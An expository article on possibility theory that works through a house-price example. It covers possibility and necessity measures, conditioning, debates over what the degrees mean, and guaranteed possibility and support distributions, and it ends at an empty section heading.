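# Possibility theory's two notions of the possible: what knowledge does not rule out and what is possible for sure

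## Two senses of "possible" and how incomplete information is modelled

Possibility theory is a mathematical theory of incomplete information. It describes what an agent, such as a person, a database or an expert system, knows about a question by giving each conceivable answer a degree from 0 to 1. An answer gets 0 if the agent rejects it as impossible and 1 if nothing the agent knows counts against it. Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the theory in 1978, although an economist and two philosophers had already developed their own graded notions of possibility. Later work, much of it by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade in Toulouse, added another kind of degree, which measures how far evidence shows that an answer is possible.

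The word "possible" is ambiguous. Someone who says that the museum may be open this afternoon may mean only that nothing they know rules it out, because they have not looked up the opening hours and have seen no notice of closure. A neighbour may say the same thing because she has found the museum open on similar afternoons. *Possibility Theory and Its Applications*, a survey by Dubois and Prade, gives the museum sentence as an example of this second sense, in which possibility rests on observed evidence. If challenged, the neighbour can cite her visits, while the first speaker can only ask why the museum should be closed. A person who knows nothing about the museum can call almost anything about it possible in the first sense, including that it is open and that it is closed, but can call nothing possible in the second.

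A question about house prices can involve both senses of "possible". Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues (2013), in *Bipolar possibilistic representations*, observe that information about the prices in an area usually combines general rules that limit the prices with reported cases. As an invented example, suppose that prices in a district fall into six bands. One general rule places every price between 150,000 and 500,000 euros with certainty. A less certain rule places prices between 200,000 and 400,000 euros. There are also reports of actual sales, a well-documented one in band 3 and a less reliable one in band 5.

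| Band | Price (thousands of euros) | What the general rules leave open | Reported sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 150 | impossible | none |
| 2 | 150 to 200 | possible to a low degree | none |
| 3 | 200 to 300 | fully possible | one, reliable |
| 4 | 300 to 400 | fully possible | none |
| 5 | 400 to 500 | possible to a low degree | one, less reliable |
| 6 | over 500 | impossible | none |

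The rules treat bands 3 and 4 alike. But a house has sold in band 3, so a price there is possible for sure, while a price in band 4 is possible only because no information counts against it. A single column of degrees would either leave out this difference or misstate it, for instance by giving band 4 a lower degree as though the rules made it less plausible. Band 5 raises the opposite problem, because the rules make a price there implausible but a moderately reliable report puts a sale there.

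### States, events and what an agent has not excluded

Modelling this information starts with a question, here which price band a particular house in the district falls into. Each band is a state of affairs, or *state*. The states are mutually exclusive and cover every case, so exactly one is the real one. The modeller decides what the states describe and how finely to divide them. They can be the values of a single attribute such as price, combinations of values of several attributes, or all the ways of assigning true and false to the sentences of a logical language.

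An *event* is a set of states. The event "the house costs more than 300,000 euros" is the set {4, 5, 6}, and it occurs if the real state is one of those three.

An agent's information is also a set of states. Dubois and Prade (2018), in *A Crash Course on Generalized Possibilistic Logic*, define an *epistemic state* as a non-empty set containing the states that the agent has not ruled out. An agent who has only the certain rule about prices is in the epistemic state {2, 3, 4, 5}. The house has only one price, so only one of these bands is correct. The reports of sales also yield a set of bands, {3, 5}, but sales can have taken place in both. The ambiguity of "possible" therefore remains in the notation, because a set can contain either the remaining candidates for one unknown value or cases that have all occurred.

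Epistemic states range from *complete knowledge*, a set with one member such as {3}, to *total ignorance*, the set of all states, here {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. One epistemic state is more informative than another if it is a proper subset of the other, as {3, 4} is of {2, 3, 4, 5}. An epistemic state must be non-empty because an agent who had ruled out every state would hold contradictory information.

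An agent believes an event if the event holds in every state the agent has left open. In the state {2, 3, 4, 5}, the agent believes that the house costs at least 150,000 euros. The agent has no belief about whether it costs more than 300,000, because that would be true in bands 4 and 5 and false in bands 2 and 3. So not believing something is different from believing its opposite. The difference disappears when the agent has complete knowledge. For example, an agent in the state {3} who does not believe that the house costs more than 300,000 believes that it does not. Dubois and Prade hold that incomplete information is exactly about this difference.

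The definition does not guarantee that the set contains the real state, because an agent with a bad rule may have ruled it out. "Epistemic" here covers whatever the agent takes to be settled, including mistaken beliefs.

### Degrees on an ordered scale

The less firm rule about house prices does not fit into a plain set. The agent would have to either ignore it, and keep {2, 3, 4, 5}, or treat it as certain, and keep {3, 4}. Possibility theory avoids the choice by grading. A *possibility distribution*, written π, is a function that gives each state a degree between 0 and 1. Degree 0 means that the agent rejects the state as impossible, and degree 1 means that the agent regards it as totally possible. If the agent is certain to degree 0.7 that the price lies in bands 3 and 4, then bands 2 and 5 keep the remaining 0.3, and the distribution over the six bands is

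π = (0, 0.3, 1, 1, 0.3, 0).

The degrees need not sum to a fixed total. Several states can have degree 1, and under total ignorance all of them do. Complete knowledge gives one state degree 1 and every other state 0. At least one state must have degree 1, a requirement called *normalisation*. If the list of states is complete, one of them is the real one, so an agent who gives them all a degree below 1 has inconsistent information. A plain epistemic state must not be empty for the same reason.

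A graded epistemic state can be broken down into plain sets. The bands with degree 1 form the set {3, 4}, and those with degree at least 0.3 form {2, 3, 4, 5}. The smaller set is the agent's bold estimate and the larger one the safe estimate, and π represents both in a single function. Any possibility distribution with finitely many degrees breaks down into nested sets in this way.

Dubois and Prade, in their survey, require only a totally ordered scale, on which any two degrees can be compared, usually with a way of reversing its order so that high possibility corresponds to low certainty of the opposite. The scale can be the interval from 0 to 1 or a short list of levels such as "impossible", "hardly possible", "fairly possible" and "fully possible". In the ordinal version of the theory, π conveys only a ranking, so replacing 0.3 with 0.2 in the distribution above would make no difference,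 because the bands would stay in the same order. People can often rank outcomes by plausibility even when they could not defend a figure for any of them. In the numerical version of the theory, the size of the degrees also matters.

### Where graded possibility came from

Philosophers have used the notions of the possible and the necessary since at least the Middle Ages, and C. I. Lewis formalized them as modal logic early in the twentieth century. In modal logic, a statement is either possible or not. The idea that possibility has degrees came from several people working on quite different problems.

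The English economist G. L. S. Shackle wanted a theory of how people decide when they face the unknown. Earl and Littleboy (2014), in *Potential Surprise and Choice*, recount that his *Expectation in Economics* (1949) rejected the use of probabilities as weights in decisions. Shackle measured disbelief instead of belief. In his procedure, as Derbyshire (2026) describes it in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, a person imagines an outcome and asks how surprised they would be if it occurred while they still saw the world as they see it now. This degree of *potential surprise* is zero for an outcome with little or nothing standing in its way, and reaches a maximum, say 10, for an outcome that seems impossible on present knowledge. Earl (2023), in *Shackle's analysis of choice under uncertainty*, attributes the disbelief to the things a person can imagine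 that would prevent the outcome.

Shackle's scale measures surprise, which falls as possibility rises. For the house, price bands 3 and 4 would carry no surprise, bands 2 and 5 some, and bands 1 and 6 the maximum. Shackle also required at least one hypothesis to carry zero surprise, which is normalisation, and gave an event the surprise of its least surprising realisation. Disbelief in one outcome does not limit disbelief in another, so a person can disbelieve in any number of rivals at once. Shackle used this freedom to add a "residual hypothesis" covering everything nobody has yet thought of, which a modeller can leave fully possible without making any other hypothesis less possible. The six price bands need no residual because they cover every price, but a list of the ways a new business might fail would need one.

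The American philosopher David Lewis studied sentences like "If I were rich, I would buy a big boat". In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, he counts such a sentence as true if some possible world in which I am rich and buy the boat is closer to the actual world than any in which I am rich and do not. Closeness means overall similarity. Lewis doubted that similarity could be measured in numbers, so he represented its degrees by nested sets of worlds around a given world, like the two nested price estimates. From closeness he obtained a relation of *comparative possibility* between events. Its main axiom states that if A is at least as possible as B, then "A or C" is at least as possible as "B or C", for any C. Dubois arrived at the same axiom independently. Lewis's ordering ranks worlds by their closeness to a given world, and no world is closer to it than that world itself. A possibility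 distribution instead ranks states by what an agent believes, so the real state may come last.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen started from courts of law, where statistics alone are poor proof of guilt, and proposed degrees of *provability* in place of ordinary probabilities. A hypothesis and its negation cannot both have a positive degree of provability, but both can have degree zero. Cohen's degrees coincide with possibility theory's degrees of certainty, the counterpart of its degrees of possibility.

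Zadeh reached possibility through language. In Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, the starting point is the fuzzy set, a set to which things belong by degrees. The age 28 belongs to the set "young", as Zadeh defines it, to a degree of about 0.7. If all we have heard is that John is young, then 0.7 is also the degree to which it is possible that John is 28. The paper's best-known example is a different one, the number of eggs that Hans ate for breakfast. Zadeh takes the possibility of a number to be the degree of ease with which Hans can eat that many:

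| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hans could easily eat four eggs, though he never does. Zadeh's degrees of possibility here describe Hans's appetite and digestion and don't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas Shackle's describe the state of mind of the person who is wondering. Dubois and Prade's survey therefore separates Zadeh's graded feasibility from Shackle's epistemic notion. The case of John fits Zadeh's notion less well. John has a definite age, and the 0.7 reflects what one vague remark leaves open about it. Having an age is neither easy nor hard, and Zadeh acknowledged that "ease" in this case is only figurative.

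### Epistemic and objective possibility

Philosophers draw a similar line between *epistemic* possibility, which depends on what somebody knows, and *objective* possibility, which depends on how the world is. The epistemic kind is common in everyday talk. C. I. Lewis and C. H. Langford, quoted in Norton's *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists* (2022), thought that "possible" more often means "consistent with everything known" than free of contradiction.

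That gloss faces a problem when people make mistakes. Ian Hacking's 1967 article "Possibility" examines the proposal that something is epistemically possible for a group if nobody in the group knows it to be false. The Japanese blog post *抜粋:ハッキング (1967) より認識的可能性の箇所(付け足しアリ)* (left-over-junk, 2009) translates the passage containing his counterexample. The mate of a salvage ship miscalculates from an old log and announces that the wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful reading of the log then shows that the ship must have gone down at least thirty miles to the south. Hacking concludes that the mate said something false, because it was never possible, even in the epistemic sense, that the wreck was in the bay, although nobody knew that at the time. He later returned to the subject in "All Kinds of Possibility" (1975).

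Possibility theory defines possibility relative to an epistemic state and leaves open whose state that is, so it does not have to decide whether the mate spoke truly. The bay was possible relative to what the mate had worked out, but not relative to what the log contained. The theory does not specify which of these an agent ought to use. A system that holds a log it has not properly read can therefore report as possible something that its own data exclude.

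Norton, a philosopher of science, objects, more basically, that ignorance is enough to make something epistemically possible. Nothing we know rules out levitating wizards on magic mountains in a universe disconnected from ours, so they count as epistemically possible. Before the Apollo missions, mountains on the far side of the moon got the same label, although the mountains on the near side were good evidence for them. Norton would call something possible only if evidence gives it at least some positive support.

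Band 4 is a milder case of the same kind, and whether Norton's complaint counts against calling it possible depends on what the answer is for. A buyer deciding how much money to have ready would be foolish to disregard band 4 just because no sale there is known. A seller who has to convince a bank that houses fetch such prices needs more than the absence of a rule against it. Band 4 would probably pass Norton's own test because houses have sold in the bands on either side, much as mountains on the near side of the moon support the possibility of mountains on the far side. It would not count as possible on a bare record of cases, which includes only the bands with a reported sale. So neither column for the house prices directly shows what is objectively possible. The rules record what the agent can exclude and the reports record what the agent can vouch for, and houses in band 4 may sell every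 month without anything showing up in either.

Benferhat and colleagues hold that possibility theory can represent both senses of "possible" in one framework if it uses two orderings of the states instead of the single one it used before. The degrees π represent *negative information*, which rules states out. The *support distribution* δ represents *positive information*, which shows states to be possible. Adding rules can only shrink the range of what remains possible, and adding reports can only widen the range of what is possible for sure. The two orderings are not independent. As Benferhat and colleagues write, "what is observed is only a part of what is possible", so an observed state cannot also be impossible.

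## Possible because not ruled out: possibility and necessity measures

The distribution π grades single states, but most questions concern events. A buyer who can spend 400,000 euros wants to know whether the house costs less than that, an event that holds in four of the six bands. Possibility theory gives each event two numbers, both derived from π.

The *possibility* of an event A is the highest degree that π gives to any state in which A holds:

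Π(A) = the maximum of π(s) over all states s in A.

The *necessity* of A measures how certain A is. It equals 1 minus the possibility of the opposite event:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

The buyer's event consists of bands 1 to 4. Its possibility is 1, because bands 3 and 4 have degree 1. The opposite event, bands 5 and 6, has possibility 0.3, which comes from band 5. So the agent is certain to degree 0.7 that the house is within the budget. One fully possible state inside an event makes the event fully possible, and one fully possible state outside it reduces its certainty to 0, however many other states there are. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of the theory's uses in statistics, describes possibility theory's calculus as based on optimisation, whereas probability theory's is based on integration.

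The two measures are easiest to understand when π takes only the values 0 and 1. An agent who keeps only the certain rule about prices has the plain set {2, 3, 4, 5} as its epistemic state. Π(A) is then 1 if A shares at least one state with that set, meaning that A is consistent with what the agent knows, and 0 otherwise. N(A) is 1 if A contains the whole set, meaning that the agent's knowledge entails A, and 0 otherwise. The agent's knowledge is consistent with the event "more than 300,000 euros" but does not entail it, so the agent has no belief about that event.

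With the less firm rule added, N(A) is 1 if A contains the agent's safe estimate, {2, 3, 4, 5}; 0.7 if A contains the bold estimate, {3, 4}, but not all of the safe one; and 0 otherwise.

### How the measures treat "and" and "or"

The most possible state in "A or B" lies in A or in B. Therefore

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).

Necessity obeys a matching law for "and". The opposite of "A and B" is "not A or not B", and its possibility is the larger of Π(not A) and Π(not B). Subtracting from 1 turns the larger value into the smaller:

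N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B)).

An agent is thus exactly as certain of two statements together as of the less certain one.

The possibility of "A and B" can fall below the minimum of the two possibilities, because different states can make A and B possible. For example, "band 2 or 3" has possibility 1 because of band 3, and "band 2 or 4" has possibility 1 because of band 4. They share only band 2, so their conjunction has possibility 0.3. Similarly, the necessity of "A or B" can exceed the maximum of the two necessities. The agent has no certainty that the price is in band 3, since it may be in band 4, and none that it is in band 4, since it may be in band 3. Yet N({3, 4}) is 0.7, so the agent is fairly certain that the price is in one of the two bands, which is ordinary when knowledge is incomplete.

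Normalisation requires some state to have degree 1. That state lies either in A or outside it, so at least one of Π(A) and Π(not A) equals 1. Therefore N(A) and N(not A) cannot both be positive, and an event that is certain to any positive degree has possibility 1.

These laws answer an objection by Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft who works on expert judgement. Cooke (2004), in *The anatomy of the squizzel*, counts possibility among the representations that compute the uncertainty of "A and B" from the uncertainties of A and B alone. In his example, he receives an email from a stranger named Quincy and believes to degree 1/2 that Quincy is a man and to degree 1/2 that Quincy is a woman. Taking the minimum, he must believe to degree 1/2 that Quincy is both. This is a sound objection to a calculus that takes the minimum for every "and", but Π does not do so. If Cooke knows nothing about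 Quincy, "man" and "woman" each have possibility 1 and necessity 0. If, as he assumes, nobody is both, the conjunction has possibility 0. Giving "man" and "woman" possibility 1/2 each would also violate normalisation. Fuzzy logic does use the minimum throughout, but for degrees of truth of vague statements. Dubois, Lang and Prade (2013), in *Automated reasoning using possibilistic logic*, separate degrees of truth from degrees of uncertainty for that reason.

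### From rules to a distribution

The rules about house prices give degrees of certainty for events. For example, "Prices lie in bands 3 and 4 with certainty 0.7" is the constraint N({3, 4}) ≥ 0.7. Many distributions satisfy it, including one that gives band 3 degree 1 and every other band 0. Adopting that distribution would mean claiming to know that the price is in band 3, which the rule does not justify.

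Possibility theory chooses among the candidates by the principle of *minimal specificity*. One distribution is at least as specific as another if it gives no state a higher degree. The principle gives each state the highest possibility that the constraints allow, so that the agent rules out nothing without a reason. For the constraint N(A) ≥ α the result is simple. The necessity of A is 1 minus the highest degree outside A, so no state outside A may have a degree above 1 − α, while the constraint sets no limit inside A. The least specific distribution therefore gives

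- degree 1 to every state in A, and
- degree 1 − α to every other state.

A statement of the form "A is certain to degree α" is a *certainty-qualified* statement. With α = 1 it rules out everything outside A, and with α = 0 it leaves the agent in total ignorance.

When there are several rules, each one sets its own upper limit on π, and the largest function that respects them all takes the lowest limit at each state. For the house prices this gives:

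| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands 2 to 5, certainty 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bands 3 and 4, certainty 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both rules (minimum) | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The bottom row is π, so Π({2, 5}) = max(0.3, 0.3) = 0.3, and N({3, 4}) = 1 − Π({1, 2, 5, 6}) = 0.7, the certainty the rule started with. Dubois and Prade note that taking the minimum agrees with classical logic, where adding a premise removes the states in which it is false. The construction also works in reverse, since a distribution can be broken down into nested sets, each with its necessity, and recovered from them.

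Under minimal specificity, a statement that asserts only a possibility adds no information by itself. Suppose an estate agent says that a price in band 5 is possible to degree 0.6, and the listener writes this as Π({5}) ≥ 0.6. The least specific distribution satisfying this constraint gives every band degree 1, just as it would without the remark. If the agent meant that sales in band 5 have taken place, representing the remark requires a different measure, guaranteed possibility.

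### Accepted, rejected or unknown

N(A) and N(not A) cannot both be positive, so there are three cases. The agent *accepts* A if N(A) is positive and *rejects* A if N(not A) is positive, that is, if Π(A) is below 1. If both necessities are 0, A is *unknown*.

| Event | Bands | Π | N | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 150,000 euros | 2 to 6 | 1 | 1 | accepted with full certainty |
| 200,000 to 400,000 | 3, 4 | 1 | 0.7 | accepted |
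| over 300,000 | 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 0 | unknown |
| 150,000 to 200,000 or 400,000 to 500,000 | 2, 5 | 0.3 | 0 | rejected with certainty 0.7 |
| over 500,000 | 6 | 0 | 0 | rejected with full certainty |

An event with necessity 0 may be unknown or rejected, so the agent also needs its possibility to tell which. In probability theory one number is enough, because if not A has probability 0, then A has probability 1. In possibility theory, N(not A) = 0 does not make A certain.

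In total ignorance, every event that is neither impossible nor true by definition has Π(A) = Π(not A) = 1. The event and its negation both have necessity 0, so the agent has no reason to accept or reject the event. These values stay the same however finely the modeller divides the prices into bands. If each band were given equal probability instead, an event's probability would depend on the number of bands, which critics give as one reason for denying that a single probability can express ignorance.

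Bands 3 and 4 both have possibility 1 and necessity 0, because Π and N do not depend on the reported sale in band 3.

### Conditional possibility

An agent may learn that A holds and want to know how possible B is now. Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, define the *conditional possibility* Π(B | A) by an equation like the one for conditional probability,

Π(A and B) = Π(B | A) ⋆ Π(A),

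where ⋆ is either the minimum or the product. Conditional necessity follows as N(B | A) = 1 − Π(not B | A).

With the product, the solution is a division:

Π(B | A) = Π(A and B) / Π(A), if Π(A) > 0.

With the minimum, the equation can have many solutions. If Π(A and B) and Π(A) are both 0.8, any value of Π(B | A) from 0.8 to 1 satisfies it. Minimal specificity again selects the largest, so for Π(A) > 0

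Π(B | A) = 1 if Π(A and B) = Π(A), and Π(B | A) = Π(A and B) otherwise.

Suppose the owner of the house reveals that the price is not in band 3 or 4. The remaining event, bands 1, 2, 5 and 6, has possibility 0.3. Under either way of conditioning, bands 2 and 5 rise to 1, while bands 1 and 6 stay at 0. The agent has given up the less firm rule about prices and kept the firm one. The two ways of conditioning agree on the house prices whatever the agent learns, because the only degrees are 0, 0.3 and 1.

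The product and minimum rules can give different results when there are several degrees of possibility. Zadeh's figures for how many eggs Hans can eat, treated here as somebody's knowledge of how many he ate, give degrees of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for five, six, seven and eight eggs. On learning that Hans ate at least five, an observer using the product rule divides these by 0.8 and gets 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The minimum rule raises only the highest remaining degree to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, giving 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

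So the minimum allows no gradual reinforcement: if learning A makes B more possible at all, it makes B fully possible. On one definition, B is independent of A if Π(B | A) = Π(B). The possibility that Hans ate at least seven eggs is 0.4 both before and after we learn that he ate at least five, so by this definition "at least seven" is independent of "at least five", even though nobody can eat seven without eating five. The relation does not hold in the other direction, since learning that he ate at least seven raises the possibility of "at least five" from 0.8 to 1. The minimum suits a scale on which only the order of the degrees matters, whereas the product suits a numerical one, so anyone who prefers the product because of this example must be able to explain what the numbers measure.

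### What the degrees mean

Cooke asks what the degree of possibility is that the Loch Ness monster exists. He has the mathematical definition and wants an *operational* one, a rule that links the number to ordinary statements or to choices. Subjective probability has such a rule. For example, John believes in a French World Cup victory at least as strongly as in an American one if he chooses a ticket that pays 10,000 dollars for a French win over one that pays the same for an American win. In the house example, it is unclear what an agent who assigns 0.3 to band 2 would have to do differently for 0.4 to be the correct number.

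Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, treats a clear interpretation as the most fundamental of six requirements for a measure of uncertainty, because people need one to assess the inputs, justify the rules of calculation and act on the results. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), who are proponents of possibility theory, acknowledge in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory* that the numerical theory had few operational definitions until then, apart from a 1982 proposal by Robin Giles and later work that built on it.

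One reply is to use the ordinal version of the theory, in which π only ranks states and the question of 0.3 against 0.4 does not arise. *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* (Dubois and Prade, 2015) distinguishes five kinds of scale, from a bare ranking to numbers that can be multiplied. A bare ranking cannot express that a state is impossible, because the lowest-ranked state may still be possible, but an ordered scale with a top and a bottom can.

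Anyone who accepts the axioms behind the ranking has to use the maximum. According to *An Ordinal View of Independence with Application to Plausible Reasoning* (2013), Dubois proved in 1986 that possibility measures are the only functions into the interval from 0 to 1 that agree strictly with a qualitative possibility ordering. The main axiom of such an ordering, which Lewis and Dubois reached separately, is that adding the same alternative C to two events does not reverse their order.

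This does not fully answer Cooke, because he also asks what it means for a French victory to be *more* possible than a Belgian one. Dubois answers in terms of preferences between acts, which Cooke considers a very significant attempt, though he finds the preferences strange. Roughly, an act's best or worst consequence determines its rank. Under this rule, someone who prefers 100 dollars to a coin toss for plus or minus a million, and 100 dollars to 99, should also prefer 100 dollars to a toss that pays a million for heads and 99 dollars for tails. The coin example favours Cooke, because its chances are known and possibility theory is meant for cases where they are not. But even someone who doesn't know the chances would seldom turn down a possible million to avoid getting one dollar less.

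Giang (2016), in *Subjective foundation of possibility theory*, derives numerical degrees of possibility from preferences, and blames the neglect of individual choice for the theory's limited adoption. Giang's agent ranks acts whose prizes lie between 0 and 1. She has a personal value τ, the sure prize she would accept in place of a prize about which she is totally ignorant. From assumptions about how she ranks roulette bets, bets under ignorance and bets on an uncertain event, Giang proves that each event A has a degree such that a ticket paying τ if A occurs, and nothing otherwise, is worth as much to her as a roulette ticket paying τ with probability equal to that degree. The degrees obey the maximum law, and at least one of A and "not A" has degree 1.

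Giang's axioms thus give the numbers an operational meaning, but only for an agent with unusual preferences. If she puts 0.3 on "band 2 or 5", a ticket that pays τ when the price is in either band is worth a 30 per cent chance of τ to her. Because bands 3 and 4 each have degree 1, she must also value a ticket on band 3 alone, or on band 4 alone, as highly as τ itself. Few people would pay the full value of the prize for each of two tickets when at most one can win.

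**Limits on probability.** The degrees can also be read as bounds on an unknown probability. A probability measure P is compatible with π if N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every event A. Π(A) is the highest probability a compatible measure can give A, and N(A) is the lowest. A measure compatible with the house prices gives probability 0 to bands 1 and 6 and at most 0.3 to bands 2 and 5 together, but it can give band 4 anything from 0 to 1. In Walley's approach, where such bounds guide betting, the agent will bet on bands 3 and 4 at rates up to 0.7 but will not bet against them at any rate. A person with a precise probability bets on or against an event at the same rate.

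On this reading, statisticians can obtain π from confidence intervals. An expert who is sure that the price lies between 150,000 and 500,000 euros, and 70 per cent confident that it lies between 200,000 and 400,000, gives exactly the π of the example. *Possibilistic inferential models* describes methods that compute π from data so that a 95 per cent confidence set has necessity 0.95. This gives the degrees a checkable meaning, because over many samples such a method gives the true value a degree of 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) uses the term *validity* for this kind of calibration. Validity requires data and a statistical model, which many rules of thumb about house prices lack.

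The reading also creates a difficulty for the minimum rule. Suppose one source is certain to degree 0.7 that the price lies in bands 3 and 4, and another is equally certain that it lies in bands 4 and 5. The minimum gives bands 3 and 5 degree 0.3 each, so "band 3 or 5" has possibility 0.3. But probabilities of 0.3 for band 3, 0.4 for band 4 and 0.3 for band 5 are consistent with both sources and give "band 3 or 5" a probability of 0.6. *A geometric and game-theoretic study of the conjunction of possibility measures* (2014) defines the combination by the probabilities that both measures allow, which gives 0.6. The two rules in the house example avoid this problem because one price range lies inside the other.

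**Degrees recovered from bets.** Dubois, Prade and Smets start instead from Smets's *transferable belief model*, in which an agent's evidence gives weights to sets of states. The weight on a set represents evidence that the answer is in that set, without narrowing it down further. In the house example, {3, 4} has weight 0.7 and {2, 3, 4, 5} has weight 0.3. An agent who has to bet divides each weight equally among the states in its set. This gives a betting rate of 0.7/2 + 0.3/4 = 0.425 for each of bands 3 and 4, and 0.3/4 = 0.075 for each of bands 2 and 5.

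An observer sees only the betting rates, which many weightings could produce. The observer should therefore pick the *least committed* weighting, the one that credits the agent with the least knowledge. Dubois and colleagues prove that the sets in this weighting are always nested, which makes it equivalent to a possibility distribution. To find the degree of a state, the observer compares its betting rate with the rate of every state, itself included, and adds up the smaller rate from each comparison. For band 2 this is 0.075 four times, or 0.3, and for band 3 it is 0.425 + 0.425 + 0.075 + 0.075 = 1. The calculation returns the original π, so the 0.3 can be derived from rates that anyone can elicit. This result depends on how one measures commitment. Two of the measures Dubois and colleagues consider give this distribution, while others give no unique answer.

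They use the same idea to justify the minimum rule, by looking for the least committed belief that refines what both sources believe. Here the choice of how to measure commitment matters more. For the two overlapping sources above, the minimum puts weight 0.7 on band 4 alone and 0.3 on all the bands. Another weighting that refines both sources puts 0.4 on band 4, 0.3 on bands 3 and 4, and 0.3 on bands 4 and 5. In the proof, they measure commitment by the total weight on sets that contain a given set, and by that measure the minimum commits the agent to less. But "band 3 or 5" is plausible to degree 0.6 under the alternative and only 0.3 under the minimum, so judged by what remains plausible, the minimum commits the agent to more.

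The method treats someone who offers equal rates on all six bands as totally ignorant, since each band's possibility is six times one sixth, or 1. That is right for a newcomer who has never heard of the district, but a person who knew that a fair lottery had picked the band would offer the same rates and be treated as equally ignorant. The journal version, *A definition of subjective possibility*, claims that the result is the least biased account of the agent's knowledge compatible with the bets. That account is certainly cautious, and it leaves out whatever the agent knows but the bets do not reveal.

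## Possible for sure: guaranteed possibility

An estate agent calls prices in band 5 possible because houses have sold at those prices. The sales set a minimum degree of possibility for band 5, whatever else is known. The general rules in the house example set maximums instead. The rule "Prices lie in bands 3 and 4 with certainty 0.7" limits the possibility of every other band to at most 0.3 and does not raise the possibility of any band.

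Benferhat and colleagues define the two kinds of information by these bounds. The statement "the price is in band 3 or 4" rules out the other four bands, but someone with better information might also rule out band 3 or band 4. The statement "all the prices in bands 3 and 4 are possible" guarantees that both bands are possible and leaves open whether prices in the other four are possible too.

Because minimal specificity would leave a lower bound without effect, Benferhat and colleagues apply the opposite principle to reports and record the result in a second function, the support distribution δ. A state has δ = 1 if the evidence fully establishes that it is possible, for instance because somebody has observed it. It has δ = 0 if nobody has reported it so far. For the house prices,

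δ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.6, 0).

### The measures Δ and ∇

The *guaranteed possibility* of an event A is the lowest degree that δ gives to any state in which A holds:

Δ(A) = the minimum of δ(s) over all states s in A.

The guaranteed possibility Δ(A) measures how far the evidence supports every state in A. Π(A) is high if A contains at least one state with a high degree, whereas a single unsupported state makes Δ(A) 0.

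| Event | Bands | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 to 300,000 euros | 3 | 1 |
| 200,000 to 300,000 or 400,000 to 500,000 | 3, 5 | 0.6 |
| 200,000 to 400,000 | 3, 4 | 0 |
| 200,000 to 500,000 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 |

The third row differs most from what the general rules imply. The agent is certain to degree 0.7 that the price is in band 3 or 4, yet the guaranteed possibility of that event is 0 because nobody has reported a sale in band 4.

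The law for "or" follows from the definition. The states of "A or B" are those of A together with those of B, so the lowest degree among them is the lower of the two minimums:

Δ(A or B) = min(Δ(A), Δ(B)).

The states of "A and B" are a selection from A and also a selection from B. Leaving states out of a set can raise its minimum but cannot lower it, and therefore

Δ(A and B) ≥ max(Δ(A), Δ(B)).

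The inequality can be strict. For example, "band 3 or 4" has guaranteed possibility 0 and "band 3 or 5" has 0.6, but their conjunction, "band 3", has 1.

Δ therefore falls or stays the same as an event widens, while Π and N rise or stay the same. Dubois, Lorini and Prade (2014), in *Nonmonotonic Desires*, explain that the law treats a proposition as a collection of situations, not as an event concerning a single real world. Vouching for a wider collection means vouching for more situations, so it takes more evidence. If Δ instead measured how plausible it is that the one real price lies in A, it could not fall as A widens, because a wider range cannot be less plausible than a narrower one inside it.

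The word "or" can work in a similar way in ordinary language. A sign that reads "visitors may park on Saturday or Sunday" normally permits parking on both days. *Knowledge-Driven versus data-driven logics*, which treats formulas as observed facts instead of beliefs, suggests that the approach can separate explicit from implicit permission. If no rule forbids parking on Friday, it might be implicitly permitted, but the sign does not explicitly permit it.

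The impossible event, which contains no states, has Δ = 1 by convention. Adding the empty event to A changes nothing, so by the "or" law Δ(A) must equal the minimum of Δ(A) and Δ(empty event). If any event has Δ = 1, the empty event must therefore have Δ = 1 too. The convention makes the impossible event "the price is in band 1 and in band 2" possible for sure, because it contains no state that lacks support. A program that reports Δ to a user should therefore first check that the event can occur.

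Like Π, Δ has a dual. The *potential necessity* of A is

∇(A) = 1 − Δ(not A),

which equals the highest value of 1 − δ(s) among the states outside A. It obeys the law ∇(A and B) = max(∇(A), ∇(B)), since "not A or not B" takes the minimum of two values of Δ and subtraction from 1 turns the minimum into a maximum. The measure is easiest to interpret when A excludes one band. "The price is not in band 3" has ∇ = 0, because a well-documented sale shows that band 3 is possible. "The price is not in band 5" has ∇ = 0.4, and "the price is not in band 4" has ∇ = 1, because no report prevents it from turning out to be necessary.

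∇ is a weak measure for events that exclude several bands. "Band 3 or 4" has ∇ = 1 because band 1, among others, has no reported sale, and the reported sale in band 5 does not change this. The event that covers all six bands is true by definition but has ∇ = 0 because of the convention about the empty event, which is its complement.

Some definitions take the minimum over π instead of δ. Dubois and Prade's *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic* does this, computing Δ from the same distribution as Π and N. Because of band 4, the choice changes the minimum for bands 3 and 4. It is 1 over π, since the rules leave both bands fully open, but 0 over δ. When Δ is computed from π, Δ(A) = 1 means that the agent has excluded nothing in A, which *Nonmonotonic Desires* describes as knowing "at most" A. Here Δ is always computed from δ, because only δ contains the reports.

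### Building δ from reports

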